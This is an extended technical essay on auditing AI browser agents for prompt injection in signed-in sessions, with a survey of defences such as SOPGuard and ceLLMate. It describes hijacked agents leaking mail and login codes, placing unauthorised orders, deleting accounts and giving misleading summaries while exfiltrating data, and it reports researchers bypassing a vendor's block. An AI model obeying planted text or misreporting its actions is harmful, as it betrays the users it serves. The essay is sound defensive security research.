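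In an invented example, the model obeys half the time. When it obeys, the agent reaches the account 60% of the time. Once there, it obtains the data half the time, and when it does, the data gets out 80% of the time.

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12

In 100 runs, the model would obey the attacker 50 times. The agent would reach the account in 30 of those runs and obtain the data in 15, and the attacker would receive it in 12. Someone testing the model alone would report a 50% success rate. Treating that as the risk to users would overstate it by a factor of about four.

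The endpoint result would also stay at 50% if the vendor changed the product. If the vendor ran the agent in a signed-out browser with no way to sign in, the harm would fall to zero because the agent could never reach the account. If the vendor instead removed the filters and confirmations, so that the data always got out, the harm would rise to 15%.

A tester also cannot measure each step separately and multiply the results. The later steps happen only in runs where the model has already followed the attacker's instructions, and those runs may be unusual. Wording that gets a model to open the user's mail may also get it to skip a confirmation. A test of confirmation prompts on ordinary tasks would then make the browser look safer than it is. Testers can avoid this problem by running the whole attack many times and recording where each run stops.

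The endpoint test may even misestimate how likely the model is to obey the attacker's text, because the model receives different input in the browser. In LayerX's CometJacking attack, for example, the text arrived as the user's own request, so a tester who presented it as page text would not have measured the model's response to the actual attack.

### When the reply gives the wrong impression

A model can appear to comply with a planted instruction without doing any harm. It may write that it has forwarded the user's mail, although it has no mail and no way to send any. The same model might be safe in a product that can only summarise. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge replied to Roesner and Kohlbrenner that it couldn't interact with or control elements on a site. If that is a real limit in the software, an instruction to fill in a form would fail even if the model tried to follow it.

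The model's description of an action can also be wrong even when the action did happen. After Zenity's unauthorised Amazon order went through, Amazon's shopping assistant described it as an Xbox arriving on Monday, but the order was for a tablet. Zenity could check the order itself, which someone reading only the chat could not have done.

False reassurance is probably the more dangerous mistake. In the email attack on the Claude extension described in Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, Claude gave the user the requested summary while the contents of the inbox went to Zenity's server. The model had refused to run openly malicious code, but it agreed to run a command that looked routine, and the harmful part arrived only when the browser ran it. A tester who read the summary would have seen that the model did what the user asked, and might not have suspected the command either.

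Testing the model alone would also have missed the harm from the redirects in the Trail of Bits audit. At an endpoint, the model would have requested the address of the article's first part, which is a sensible way to read a multi-part article. Only a signed-in browser would have reached the user's mail.

Long tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of obeying planted text each time it chooses an action. A test with a single reply would make it look fairly safe. Over 20 actions, if the chances were independent, it would obey at least once in about 33% of tasks. Real chances wouldn't be independent, since planted text that fails once may well fail again, but one reply still can't show how the model behaves over a whole task. Dataconomy described OpenAI's resignation letter example as a deception over several steps,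 from processing the inbox to writing the message.

An agent's memory can delay the mistake further. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest a case in which an agent detects a phishing page that gives a false phone number for the user's bank, but the page's text still enters the chat history. When the user later asks for the bank's number, the agent may give the false one because it no longer links that number to the phishing page. The researchers didn't test this attack, but they did see Atlas attribute some remembered text to the wrong page.

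### What vendors accepted as proof

Vendors' decisions on vulnerability reports suggest what a demonstration must include to persuade them. These decisions are better evidence of company policy than of what an attack can do, because a company that rejects a report may be wrong and has an interest in playing down flaws in its own product.

OpenAI responded to two reports about Atlas in early 2026. It declined the one from Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who had used their own test pages and a simplified injection. It acknowledged Zenity's report on the WhatsApp messages and the Amazon order, and wrote of "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection". The reports differed in other ways, but OpenAI said it declined the first because the report lacked a full end-to-end injection.

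This supports testing the whole attack more than it supports using real accounts. OpenAI's stated objection was to the injection, and a stronger injection on the same invented pages might have met that objection. Some vendors were also willing to discuss the design weakness without seeing a full attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner described the responses they received from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful.

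Accounts of the other vendors' replies conflict. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's project page lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined the report and among those that hadn't replied. Their paper lists it only among those that hadn't replied, along with Anthropic and Perplexity. A later University of Washington article also lists Firefox and Anthropic as not having replied, but lists Perplexity as having declined. Firefox therefore seems not to have replied, and the project page probably lists it by mistake, in place of Perplexity, among the vendors that declined.

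Perplexity's rejection of the CometJacking report is harder to interpret. LayerX submitted its findings on August 27, 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Yet LayerX describes the theft of email and calendar data, which is a clear security impact. A Perplexity spokesperson told TIME that the report was poorly worded and that LayerX hadn't answered requests for clarification. Without the original report, outsiders can't tell whether LayerX failed to explain the theft or Perplexity failed to recognise it.

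Demonstrating an attack on live accounts doesn't guarantee that a report will be accepted either. Zenity Labs sent Anthropic two reports about the Claude extension through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The first, sent on December 27, 2025, described how instructions planted in an email could be used to run scripts on any site. It was closed a month later as "Informative", a label generally used for reports that don't call for an immediate fix. The second, sent on January 12, showed account takeovers. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate, and Anthropic later ruled it ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek reported that the findings were classed as informative, which is true only of the first report.

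Anthropic did fix ShadowPrompt, the flaw that let any website send prompts to the same extension. Koi Security had demonstrated it by gaining lasting access to a Google account's mail, files and contacts. ShadowPrompt was about as severe as Zenity's attacks, but it came from specific coding mistakes that programmers could correct. Zenity's attacks relied on the model obeying text in an email, a problem nobody has fully solved. This may explain why Anthropic treated them differently, though Zenity's report doesn't give Anthropic's reasons.

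Vendors can also object to a test's starting conditions. In November 2025, the security company SquareX showed how a malicious extension posing as one of Comet's own could be used to install ransomware. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that the scenario was "contrived", because someone would first have to persuade the user to load the extension by hand, but it still added some protection against the method. SquareX's test ran in the real product and ended in real damage, so the dispute was about whether an attacker could plausibly persuade a user to load the extension.

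Perplexity reacted more directly when Zenity showed that Comet's agent could read files on a user's computer and send them out. According to Zenity, the company blocked the agent's access to local files. Zenity then got around the block twice. Testing the model alone could not have revealed either gap, because the block was in the browser.

### What tests without live accounts can show

Endpoint tests do measure susceptibility, and they are the better choice for some purposes, such as changing only the model to see which one obeys an attacker's instructions less often. This is useful because vendors often change several things at once. In December 2025, OpenAI gave Atlas a newly trained model and stronger surrounding safeguards in the same update. Dataconomy reported that the updated agent flagged the attack in OpenAI's resignation-letter example to the user, but outsiders couldn't tell how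 much of the improvement came from the model. An endpoint test of the old and new models could have helped to show this.

Such tests are also fast enough to find rare failures. BrowseSafe++ automated its test and could reword each failed injection dozens of times, while SOPBench tested by hand and ran each pairing only a few times in Atlas and Comet. A model that obeys an injection once in a thousand attempts would probably show no failures in a browser test that small.

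A stronger objection is that researchers have got striking results in a real browser without any live accounts. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a program that generates hostile pages, opens them in an isolated tab and triggers the assistant. Each page contains a link or button that the assistant has no good reason to click. If the assistant doesn't click it, a language model rewrites the page and the program tries again. Every tool Cohen tested blocked all the simple attacks, but by the tenth round even the best-performing tools failed in 58% to 74% of cases.

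Cohen reports no false positives, because the program counts only actual clicks and ignores what the assistant writes. Clicks are a much better signal than the text of a reply. But the click is harmless in itself, so the failure rate measures how often the assistant acts on planted text, not how often an attacker would get anything from an account. Cohen's result still shows that researchers don't need a signed-in mailbox to demonstrate that an agent will act on such text.

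Researchers don't necessarily need a real account to study sessions. To test whether the assistants saw personalised pages, Roesner and Kohlbrenner used only one invented cookie and a page that said Alice liked pigs if the browser held the cookie and cows if it didn't. SOPBench used invented private pages to show that agents would carry data between sites.

Other findings depended on how real services behaved, so they needed live accounts. The Reddit attack used Perplexity's login system and a code delivered to Gmail. Zenity's attacks on Atlas used WhatsApp and Amazon. None of the findings required an unsuspecting person's credentials, because researchers could use accounts they had opened themselves. In the Washington study, the lead researcher owned every account. Guardio's fake shop needed saved card details but no session with any shop.

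Simulated accounts contain only the behaviour their builders thought to include, and more runs can't fix that. Someone building an imitation of Perplexity for a security test would probably have included a login page and an inbox for the codes, but would have been much less likely to reproduce what happened when the agent added a full stop to the site's name. Without that behaviour, the agent would have found the user already logged in, and the attack would have stopped before Perplexity sent a code.

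## Building a signed-in test that is realistic and safe

A tester needs accounts that an agent could really misuse, set up so that misuse harms nobody outside the test. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a web page can make an AI browser steal an order number from the user's mailbox. The tester can own nearly everything involved except the browser and the mail service.

### The accounts and the page

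The auditor starts with a new browser profile, which keeps personal cookies, saved passwords and cards out of the agent's reach. But a new profile doesn't clear the assistant's memory. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that nearly all the assistants they tested saved chat history to the user's account with the vendor, so old history could return when the auditor signs in. The auditor therefore also needs a new account with the vendor, and a new chat for each run.

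Next the auditor creates a mailbox just for the test, signs in, and fills it with invented mail. One message contains a marker, a string that appears nowhere else, such as a made-up order number. If that number later turns up on the auditor's server, it must have come from that message. Using a different number for each run also shows which run the data came from. The marker should look like ordinary data, because a label such as "test data" might change how the model behaves.

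The auditor puts the planted text on a harmless page they own. The text instructs the agent to find the order number and send it to a server that only records what it receives. The auditor also runs the test on a copy of the page without the planted text. If the number still reaches the server, the planted text isn't the cause.

The auditor logs the pages the browser opens, the agent's clicks and typing, and every network request with its destination. An order number that reaches the auditor's server counts as a theft, but one in traffic to Perplexity's servers doesn't, because Comet sends page content there in normal use. The log search should also cover encoded forms of the number, since in one of Trail of Bits' attacks the agent encoded the mail before sending it. The auditor also checks the account itself, because an agent can send an email or change a setting without contacting the auditor's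 server.

### What has to be real

How much the auditor can simulate depends on the claim being tested. An imitation mail site can show that Comet's agent will act on planted text in some signed-in account, but not that an attacker can take over a Perplexity account.

| Part | Can the tester simulate it? | What a substitute loses |
|---|---|---|
| AI browser | Not if the finding is about a product | The vendor's page reader, filters and confirmation prompts |
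| Session | The login must work, but the site can be an imitation | The real site's login codes, security checks and quirks |
| Mail and orders | Yes | Clutter, since an agent may find a planted email more easily among ten messages than among ten thousand |
| Page with the planted text | Yes | The surrounding comments, and any filtering by the site that would host it |
| Attacker's server | Yes | Very little |
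| User | Yes, with a script | Real inattention or suspicion, especially at a confirmation prompt |
| Payment | Yes, with an imitation shop | The bank's fraud checks |

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on imitations of a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database manager, all running on a closed network. The researchers, from Northeastern University and Mozilla, could inspect each site's stored data and restore it after every run, so even if an agent deleted a whole account, they could bring it back and try again. Preparing the sites took more than a third of one typical run of about 15 minutes.

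Unlike a signed-in browser, the test setup didn't share sessions between sites, so in attacks that crossed from one site to another, the agent signed in to the second site with stored credentials. In one run, an agent managing a code repository signed in to the forum, which had nothing to do with its task, and deleted the user's account there. This shows what an agent may do with a password, but not with a session that was already open. The two agents tested, BrowserUse and Agent-E, are open-source tools with no dedicated defences against prompt injection, so the results don't carry over to Comet or Atlas.

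### Protecting everyone else

A comment planted on Reddit to test one agent can also reach other people's agents. A private test page avoids this but loses the realism of the actual site. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that avoids both problems by sitting between the tester's agent and the web. When the agent requests a page, the program fetches the real one, adds the planted text, and passes the altered copy to the agent. The site itself never changes, so nobody else can come across the text.

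The tester can choose from 820 attack texts taken from six earlier collections, three ways of disguising them, and six positions on the page. An ordinary commenter couldn't write in some of those positions, such as inside a script, so a test of a Reddit-style attack should avoid them. The tool alters only HTML pages, so it would probably miss a message that a mail site loads separately as data. Chen and colleagues describe the tool but give no success rates for it.

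The test's receiving server is separate from the agent, partly so that the test equipment doesn't influence the agent's behaviour. It receives only what a real attacker would receive, so its records are good evidence of a leak but reveal little about attacks that fail partway. If the agent opened the mailbox and then stopped, the server would record nothing, just as if the agent had ignored the attacker's text.

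Some actions can affect other people even when the tester owns the account. Anyone repeating Zenity's WhatsApp attack should use a contact list that holds only their own accounts. A test order should be cheap, go to the tester's address, and use the tester's money. A test mailbox shouldn't contain anyone's real correspondence, because the browser may send the messages to its vendor even if the attack fails.

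Owning an account also doesn't give someone permission to attack the site behind it. If the site's terms forbid test accounts or automated access, the tester needs the operator's agreement or an imitation site. OpenAI's (2026) programme that rewards outsiders for reporting safety problems requires tests involving MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third party. Roesner and Kohlbrenner largely avoided the issue by experimenting on their own pages, though they first explored some public sites, such as news pages. They worked by hand, so they put no more load on servers than an ordinary user would.

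They also gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Notice doesn't always lead to a fix. Syros and colleagues reported their attacks to the makers of BrowserUse and Agent-E, and neither had replied by June 16, 2026.

### Scoring how far an attack got

A single pass or fail hides too much. The auditor can instead record the furthest stage each run reached.

| Stage | Evidence |
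|---|---|
| The agent obeyed the text | It took a step that served the planted text and not the user's request |
| It reached the account | A page loaded that only a signed-in user can see |
| Data left, or the action was complete | The marker arrived at the receiving server, or the account shows the change |

The auditor should also note why a run stopped. The model may have refused, a filter may have intervened, or the browser may have asked the user to confirm. The tester must decide beforehand how to answer such prompts, since approving some and declining others would make the runs impossible to compare.

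A test should count runs in which the agent never saw the planted text separately from refusals. Otherwise, the agent would look more resistant than it was. When Syros and colleagues' tool planted text in new forum posts, other posts soon buried them and the agent never read them. The tool tries new wording if the agent ignored the text, and another place on the site if the agent never saw it.

Syros and colleagues scored an attack as partial if the agent adopted the attacker's goal, and as end-to-end if the agent also achieved that goal. Their main test ran BrowserUse with OpenAI's GPT-4o five times on each of 11 harmful goals. Summed across goals, the published results show that the agent adopted the goal in 43 of the 55 runs but achieved it in only 18. Each run was a search for a working attack, so these figures don't give the success rate of any single attack text.

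The choice of score can change which model looks safer. When an attack aimed to delete the user's forum account, GPT-4o adopted that goal in all five runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in four, so GPT-4o looks slightly worse by that measure. But GPT-4o deleted the account only once, while GPT-4.1 deleted it in all four runs where it adopted the goal. Syros and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often abandoned the attack partway through and returned to the user's task. Five runs per model are too few to be sure of the difference, but a tester who recorded only whether the models adopted the goal would have missed it.

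Another goal was to add a webhook, a setting that would report the repository's activity to an outside address. BrowserUse adopted this goal in four or all of the five runs (the paper gives both figures) but never achieved it. Syros and colleagues blame the long form the agent had to fill in. If they are right, a more capable model could add the webhook even with the same safeguards in place.

For the last stage, the best evidence comes from the site itself. Syros and colleagues used a language model to judge each run from its log, but for some goals their tool also checked the site directly. After an attempt to delete a repository, for instance, the tool requested the repository's page to see whether it was gone. A person then verified each of the 44 successful attacks reported across all their tests.

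### How many runs are enough

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a few failed attacks prove little. If an attack works with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that the failures leave reasonably possible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% upper bound. If an attack fails in all three runs, the bound is about 63%, because an attack that works 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

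| Runs, all without success | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An agent can look safe by chance if a test runs each case only a few times. For SOPBench, the benchmark for data carried between sites, Wang and colleagues ran each pairing of sites in Atlas only three times. Atlas leaked nothing in three runs when the planted text asked it to put airline data on GitHub, and nothing in three runs when the text asked for workplace documents. Across all ten kinds of data, Atlas leaked to GitHub in 12 of 30 runs, or 40%. If the rate were 40% for every kind, about two of the ten sets of three runs would show no leak by chance, as happened here, so these results don't show that airline data and workplace documents were safe.

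An attack that fails in all 100 test runs could still work 3% of the time. At that rate, about 300 attacks would succeed if 10,000 people's agents read the page. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same, and it applies only to the attack wording tested.

Attackers can also try more than once. When US government testers repeated their attacks for NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases. Testers who tried each attack only once would have missed that increase.

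OpenAI's reward programme instead requires an attack to hijack the agent into a harmful action or a leak at least 50% of the time. Five successes in five runs would be fairly strong evidence of that, since an attack that worked exactly half the time would manage it only about 3% of the time. Five successes in ten would match the threshold, but the true rate could easily be as low as 22%. The rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it isn't a measure of safety, because an agent can be vulnerable to attacks that fall well below the threshold. The attack on Opera Neon, for example, worked for Opera's team one time in ten.

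### Versions and dates

A product can change during a long series of runs. Gemini in Chrome couldn't type into a page when Roesner and Kohlbrenner began their study, but it could after Google released Auto Browse in late January 2026. In their early experiments, ChatGPT in Atlas with agent mode off sometimes included text from frames, but later it consistently left that text out. They traced the first change to an announced update but could only guess that the model's training caused the second.

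Testers should record the browser version, the model name, the settings and the date of every run. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so it can change while the browser version stays the same. Repeating one reference attack at the start and end of each day would help reveal such a change. Testers should also record the exact planted text, because correcting three spellings was enough to stop an attack in the Comet audit.

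Small samples also make it hard to tell whether an update helped. Suppose an attack works in five of ten runs before an update and two of ten after it. If the update did nothing, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in six.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Running hundreds of attacks by hand is slow, and a person has to think of each one. The model that found the resignation-letter attack on Atlas automates this work. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI describes the search as a loop:

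1. The attacker model writes a candidate text.
2. It sends the text to a simulator, which works out how the agent would behave on meeting it.
3. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.

The trace is much more informative than a pass or fail result because it can show whether the agent overlooked the text, recognised it as an attack, or started to obey and then stopped. Each of these calls for a different revision. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over both criminals and independent auditors.

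OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the harmful tasks are long and success becomes clear only at the end. It reports that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. But OpenAI doesn't give a success rate or say how many attacks were found. It also doesn't explain how closely the simulator matches the released browser, or how many of the attacks that succeeded in the simulator also worked in that browser.

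An attack that works in a simulator may fail in a live account because the real site asks for the password again or sends a code to the user's phone. A simulator may also miss an attack that depends on a redirect or a login rule that its builders left out. The attacker learns from the simulator's rewards, and it would get none for exploring behaviour that the simulator lacks.

### Fuzzing inside the browser

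Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and watching for failures. Cohen adapted it to AI browsers with a program that keeps rewriting a hostile page until the assistant clicks a planted link or button. The program starts from 248 page templates and gives the assistant up to 30 seconds on each page. A language model rewrites the page using the results of the last five attempts. In 30% of rounds, the program instead picks a template at random to avoid getting stuck refining one idea. A round takes about 10 to 13 seconds.

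The design is sound, but the failure rates of 58% to 74% are not evidence about any released browser, although the paper's summary presents them that way. In the body of the paper, Cohen calls them "illustrative" and "projected" and explains that the test agent was an in-house simulation. The formula for the trend doesn't fit the projected rates either, since it gives a failure rate of about 50% by the third round, where the projections range from 0% to 8%.

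Cohen also compares how well three models write attacks, giving each 100 rounds against the simplified agent. Pages written by two versions of Meta's Llama succeeded 5 and 8 times, and those by an unnamed advanced model succeeded 15 times. The advanced model first succeeded in round 7, compared with rounds 18 and 23 for the other two. Cohen labels these figures illustrative too, so they are an example of the comparisons the program could make rather than evidence of which model writes the best attacks.

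Even with a real AI browser as its target, the program would miss much that a test on a live account would reveal. Cohen notes that the program could imitate a signed-in user, but it detects clicks with a listener on the test page, which can't monitor a Gmail tab. If the agent ignored the planted link but opened the mailbox and sent a login code elsewhere, the program could record the attack as failed. The 30-second limit would also cut off many longer attacks.

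Automated search is still useful for deciding what to try in a live account. Syros and colleagues' tool first sends each candidate text to the model alone, in the same context the agent would give it, and keeps those that draw the model away from its task. It then tests those texts on the whole agent, using the imitation sites. In a later test, attacks found this way succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, compared with 6 of 30 for fixed texts from an older benchmark called WASP. The comparison favors the tool because the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. But this kind of search can reduce thousands of candidates to a few dozen, which a tester can then run by hand in a signed-in browser.

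## Defences that limit what the session lends the agent

Training can make a model less likely to obey planted text. Other defences restrict what the agent can reach or do when the model obeys it anyway. Some of these reduce the agent's usefulness much more than others.

### Taking the session away

The bluntest defence is to run the agent without the user's sessions. In Atlas's signed-out mode, the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies and could not access the user's accounts unless the user specifically approved it, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. This mode would have prevented the Reddit attack from reaching the user's Gmail account.

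A signed-out agent also can't reorder coffee or answer mail. OpenAI therefore recommended signed-out mode for tasks that need no account, and otherwise suggested signing in only to the sites a task requires. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, advising users to keep the signed-in mode for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". But a trusted site can still carry untrusted text, as Reddit and Gmail do when they deliver messages written by strangers.

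Trail of Bits went further and recommended running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance that can't read or change the user's cookies, history or stored site data. If a planted link signs the agent in to an attacker's account, the user's own browser is unaffected. The drawback is that users have to sign in again inside the separate browser to any account they want the agent to use. The firm also suggested replacing general browsing tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that handles only Gmail. An agent might need dozens of these, and it still couldn't use a site that none of them covered.

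A vendor can also block an agent from whole categories of site. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, it blocked Claude from financial services, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. This protects a bank account without relying on the model's judgement, but it doesn't protect the mailbox. Atlas instead let users hide chosen pages from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*, but they had to know in advance which pages to hide.

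These defences don't help when the task requires the account that contains the planted text. Someone who wants an agent to sort their mail has to give it access to their mailbox, and an attacker can send mail there. Signing out also doesn't remove private information already in the conversation.

### Asking the user

A browser can keep the user logged in but pause the agent before important actions. OpenAI advised Atlas users that, when the agent asked for confirmation, they should check both the action and any information it would share.

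Atlas was meant to pause its agent on sensitive sites unless the user kept the tab active, a feature Stuckey called Watch Mode. The day after Atlas launched, Willison tested this on GitHub and an online banking site. The agent carried on both times, even after he switched to another application. He tested only two sites, and OpenAI may have extended the feature later. Even when Watch Mode works, it only checks that the tab is active. The user may not be looking at it, or may not understand what the agent is doing.

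Confirmation prompts have a related weakness, which is that a person who approves twenty sensible requests in a row will probably not read the twenty-first carefully. Trail of Bits saw the same problem in one of its own suggestions, showing users the exact text the browser is about to give the model. This preview would have revealed the transparent text in the Opera Neon attack. But the firm thought people were unlikely to read long documents thoroughly and might accept them blindly, which it called "security theater". It expected previews to work better for short text, or alongside software that flags suspicious passages.

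Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* describes a setting that moves some of these decisions from the user to software. Claude checks each action for risk and for hidden instructions, carries out those that seem lower-risk, and blocks or stops for anything that looks unsafe. This is the default in the extension's Cowork side panel. The screening avoids the problem of users approving actions out of habit, but an attacker may be able to write text that misleads the check as well as the agent.

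### Counting origins

Some defences track where the agent has been, and use that to decide what it may do next. Trail of Bits proposed that the browser keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and apply a simple rule:

- If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
- If it contains several, the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which one influenced the model.

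Each file counts as a separate origin. A web search brings in text from many sites and can also carry data out, so the agent may search only while the list is empty.

This rule would have stopped the Reddit attack at its first step. Once the agent read the thread, Reddit would have been on the list, and the agent couldn't have opened the Perplexity account page. The attacks from the Trail of Bits audit, which used a redirect to load Gmail, would also have failed. Even if the browser allowed the redirect, the list would contain both Gmail and the auditors' site, and the agent could no longer send the mail anywhere.

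The rule would also block much of what people want from an agent. After reading an article, the agent couldn't email a summary through Gmail, and after reading one shop's prices, it couldn't look at another's. The rule doesn't protect one part of a site from another, so the malicious Instagram message could still have made the agent copy other messages into a reply. Trail of Bits presented the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research, and gave no test results.

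Agent Origin Sets, a less restrictive system in Google's Chrome, controls which origins an agent can use and whether it can only read them or also write to them. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) consider those two levels too coarse. Permission to write on a shopping site, for example, covers both adding an item to the cart and paying for it.

### SOPGuard

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, tracks individual pieces of text instead of whole conversations. It works in four steps:

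1. **Label.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin.
2. **Carry the labels forward.** When the model produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard has the model identify which stored pieces it used. The new text receives all their labels.
3. **Compare.** Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard checks the text's labels against that page's origin.
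4. **Ask.** If any label differs, a pop-up names the origins involved, and the agent can't type the text unless the user approves.

In symbols, let O(*x*) be the set of origins attached to a text *x*. If the model derived *x* from the pieces *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, then

O(*x*) = O(*d*₁) ∪ … ∪ O(*d*ₖ)

and SOPGuard asks the user if O(*x*) contains any origin other than that of the page where the agent is about to type.

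Wang and colleagues didn't test the Reddit attack, but under their rules SOPGuard should label the thread's text as Reddit's when the agent reads it. When the agent copies the user's email address from the Perplexity account page, the address should get Perplexity's label. The first pop-up should appear when the agent tries to type the address into the login form, because the full stop at the end of the form's host name makes it a different origin from the account page. The two host names look almost identical, so a user could easily approve the transfer.

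Next the agent reads the login code, which gets Gmail's label. The reply to the attacker, to be posted on Reddit, contains the address and the code, so it carries the labels of Perplexity and Gmail. A second pop-up appears before the agent can type the reply. A user who only wanted a summary would have good reason to refuse, and the attacker would then receive neither the address nor the code.

With SOPGuard, the rate of leaks between sites on SOPBench fell to zero, even in the test where a private page appeared in a frame and there was no attacker. A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a leak, so the result shows that SOPGuard stopped the agent and asked, but not how often real people would click "approve" out of habit. Users would see these requests often, because even emailing a summary of an article moves text from one origin to another.

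SOPGuard increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. At the low end, the average task in one benchmark took about 135 seconds instead of 132. The researchers found no statistically detectable loss in how well the agent did its tasks. They didn't say how much the extra model calls cost.

The second step is the weakest because it relies on a model. Wang and colleagues compared labels from several models with human labels for text drawn from two to ten sites. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. If the model wrongly gives stolen text the label of the page where the agent is typing, no pop-up appears.

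The researchers also tried to cause this mistake deliberately by planting text that told the model the current page was the only source of what it was about to write. In a sample of 100 cases, handwritten versions hardly increased the number of leaks. Versions revised by a model increased it slightly, but took far more attempts. The attacker has to persuade the agent both to steal the data and to mislabel it. Exact copies of stored text are harder to disguise, because SOPGuard can look them up without using the model.

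### Harm within one site

SOPGuard compares origins, so it cannot detect an attack that stays on one site. In OpenAI's example, the instructions to resign arrived in the user's mailbox and the agent sent the resignation letter from the same mailbox, so all the labels would match. An instruction to delete an account might require only clicks, which would leave no text to check.

Some cross-site attacks might also get through. Wang and colleagues say the check runs when the agent types or fills in text, but they don't say whether it also runs when the agent opens a web address that contains private data. In the Trail of Bits audit, the agent leaked the user's mail by opening such an address. A browser maker that adopted SOPGuard would need to check those requests too.

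### Permission for each request

ceLLMate, the system that Meng and colleagues built, can restrict actions within a site. It is difficult to write rules about clicks, because clicking the same spot on a screen may open a message on one page and delete it on another. But a click that changes something in an account normally makes the browser send a request to the site's server, and those requests have more stable meanings. ceLLMate therefore checks the requests.

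A website's developers first publish what Meng and colleagues call an agent sitemap, which shows what each kind of request does, such as viewing the cart or placing an order. The developers, or others the user trusts, then write permissions for those actions, some with conditions, for example allowing an order of up to $50. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the smallest set of permissions the task needs. The model receives only the task and the descriptions of the permissions, so text planted on a web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the set, which then stays fixed until the user changes it.

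To test the ceLLMate sandbox, the researchers assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted harmful actions on the code-hosting site GitLab, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, when the user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. ceLLMate blocked all 12. The scripts did not have to persuade a model, so better wording could not have changed this result.

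Choosing the permissions is less certain. Three leading models picked the right ones for more than 94% of tasks in each category. On 32 shopping tasks whose permissions needed extra details, such as a spending limit, the models got both right in 26 to 31 cases. Even a correct limit can leave a loophole, since an agent allowed to spend $50 might place two orders of $49. ceLLMate can prevent this by counting requests.

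The main obstacle to using ceLLMate is that websites have to publish and maintain the maps. Checking requests also made page loading 7.25% to 15% slower, depending on the size of the map. A request to summarise "this page" would get no permissions, because ceLLMate requires the user to name the site. ceLLMate doesn't check WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. It also can't prevent misuse of a permitted action. For example, if the agent is allowed to comment on an issue, ceLLMate doesn't examine what the comment contains.

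Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate as a Chrome extension and assumed that no malicious extension was interfering with it. The BragJack attack, which wasn't aimed at ceLLMate, showed that such extensions are a real concern for AI browsers. The Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported in *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026) that Chrome and Edge had fixes for the attack by September 22. A browser maker could avoid the problem by building ceLLMate's sandbox into the browser.

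The table shows how four of these defences would apply to attacks described earlier. The entries are inferences from the defences' published rules, because the developers did not run these attacks.

| Attack | Signed-out browser | Counting origins | SOPGuard | ceLLMate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login code posted on Reddit | Stopped at Gmail's login page | Stopped when the agent tries to leave Reddit | The user can refuse | Stopped if the task allows only Reddit |
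| Gmail text sent out in a web address | Stopped at Gmail's login page | Stopped | Unclear, since the agent types nothing | Stopped if the task doesn't include Gmail |
| Instagram messages copied into an Instagram chat | The task needs the session | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped if the task allows only reading |
| Resignation letter sent from the user's mailbox | The task needs the session | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped if setting an automatic reply doesn't include sending mail |

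### One element at a time

In October 2026, Iqbal proposed INTACT, a defence that needs no help from websites. It uses information the browser already has about a page, such as whether an element is a link, a text box or plain text. It also records which company's script created or changed each element.

After finding the relevant part of the page, the model checks one element at a time, without seeing the text of the others, and decides whether the task requires clicking, typing or selecting there. A planted note that tells the agent to press a button elsewhere doesn't affect whether the model presses it, because the model checks the button without seeing the note. If the model tries to click the note itself, INTACT blocks the click, since plain text isn't clickable. INTACT also asks for the user's approval before acting on anything supplied by an outside company.

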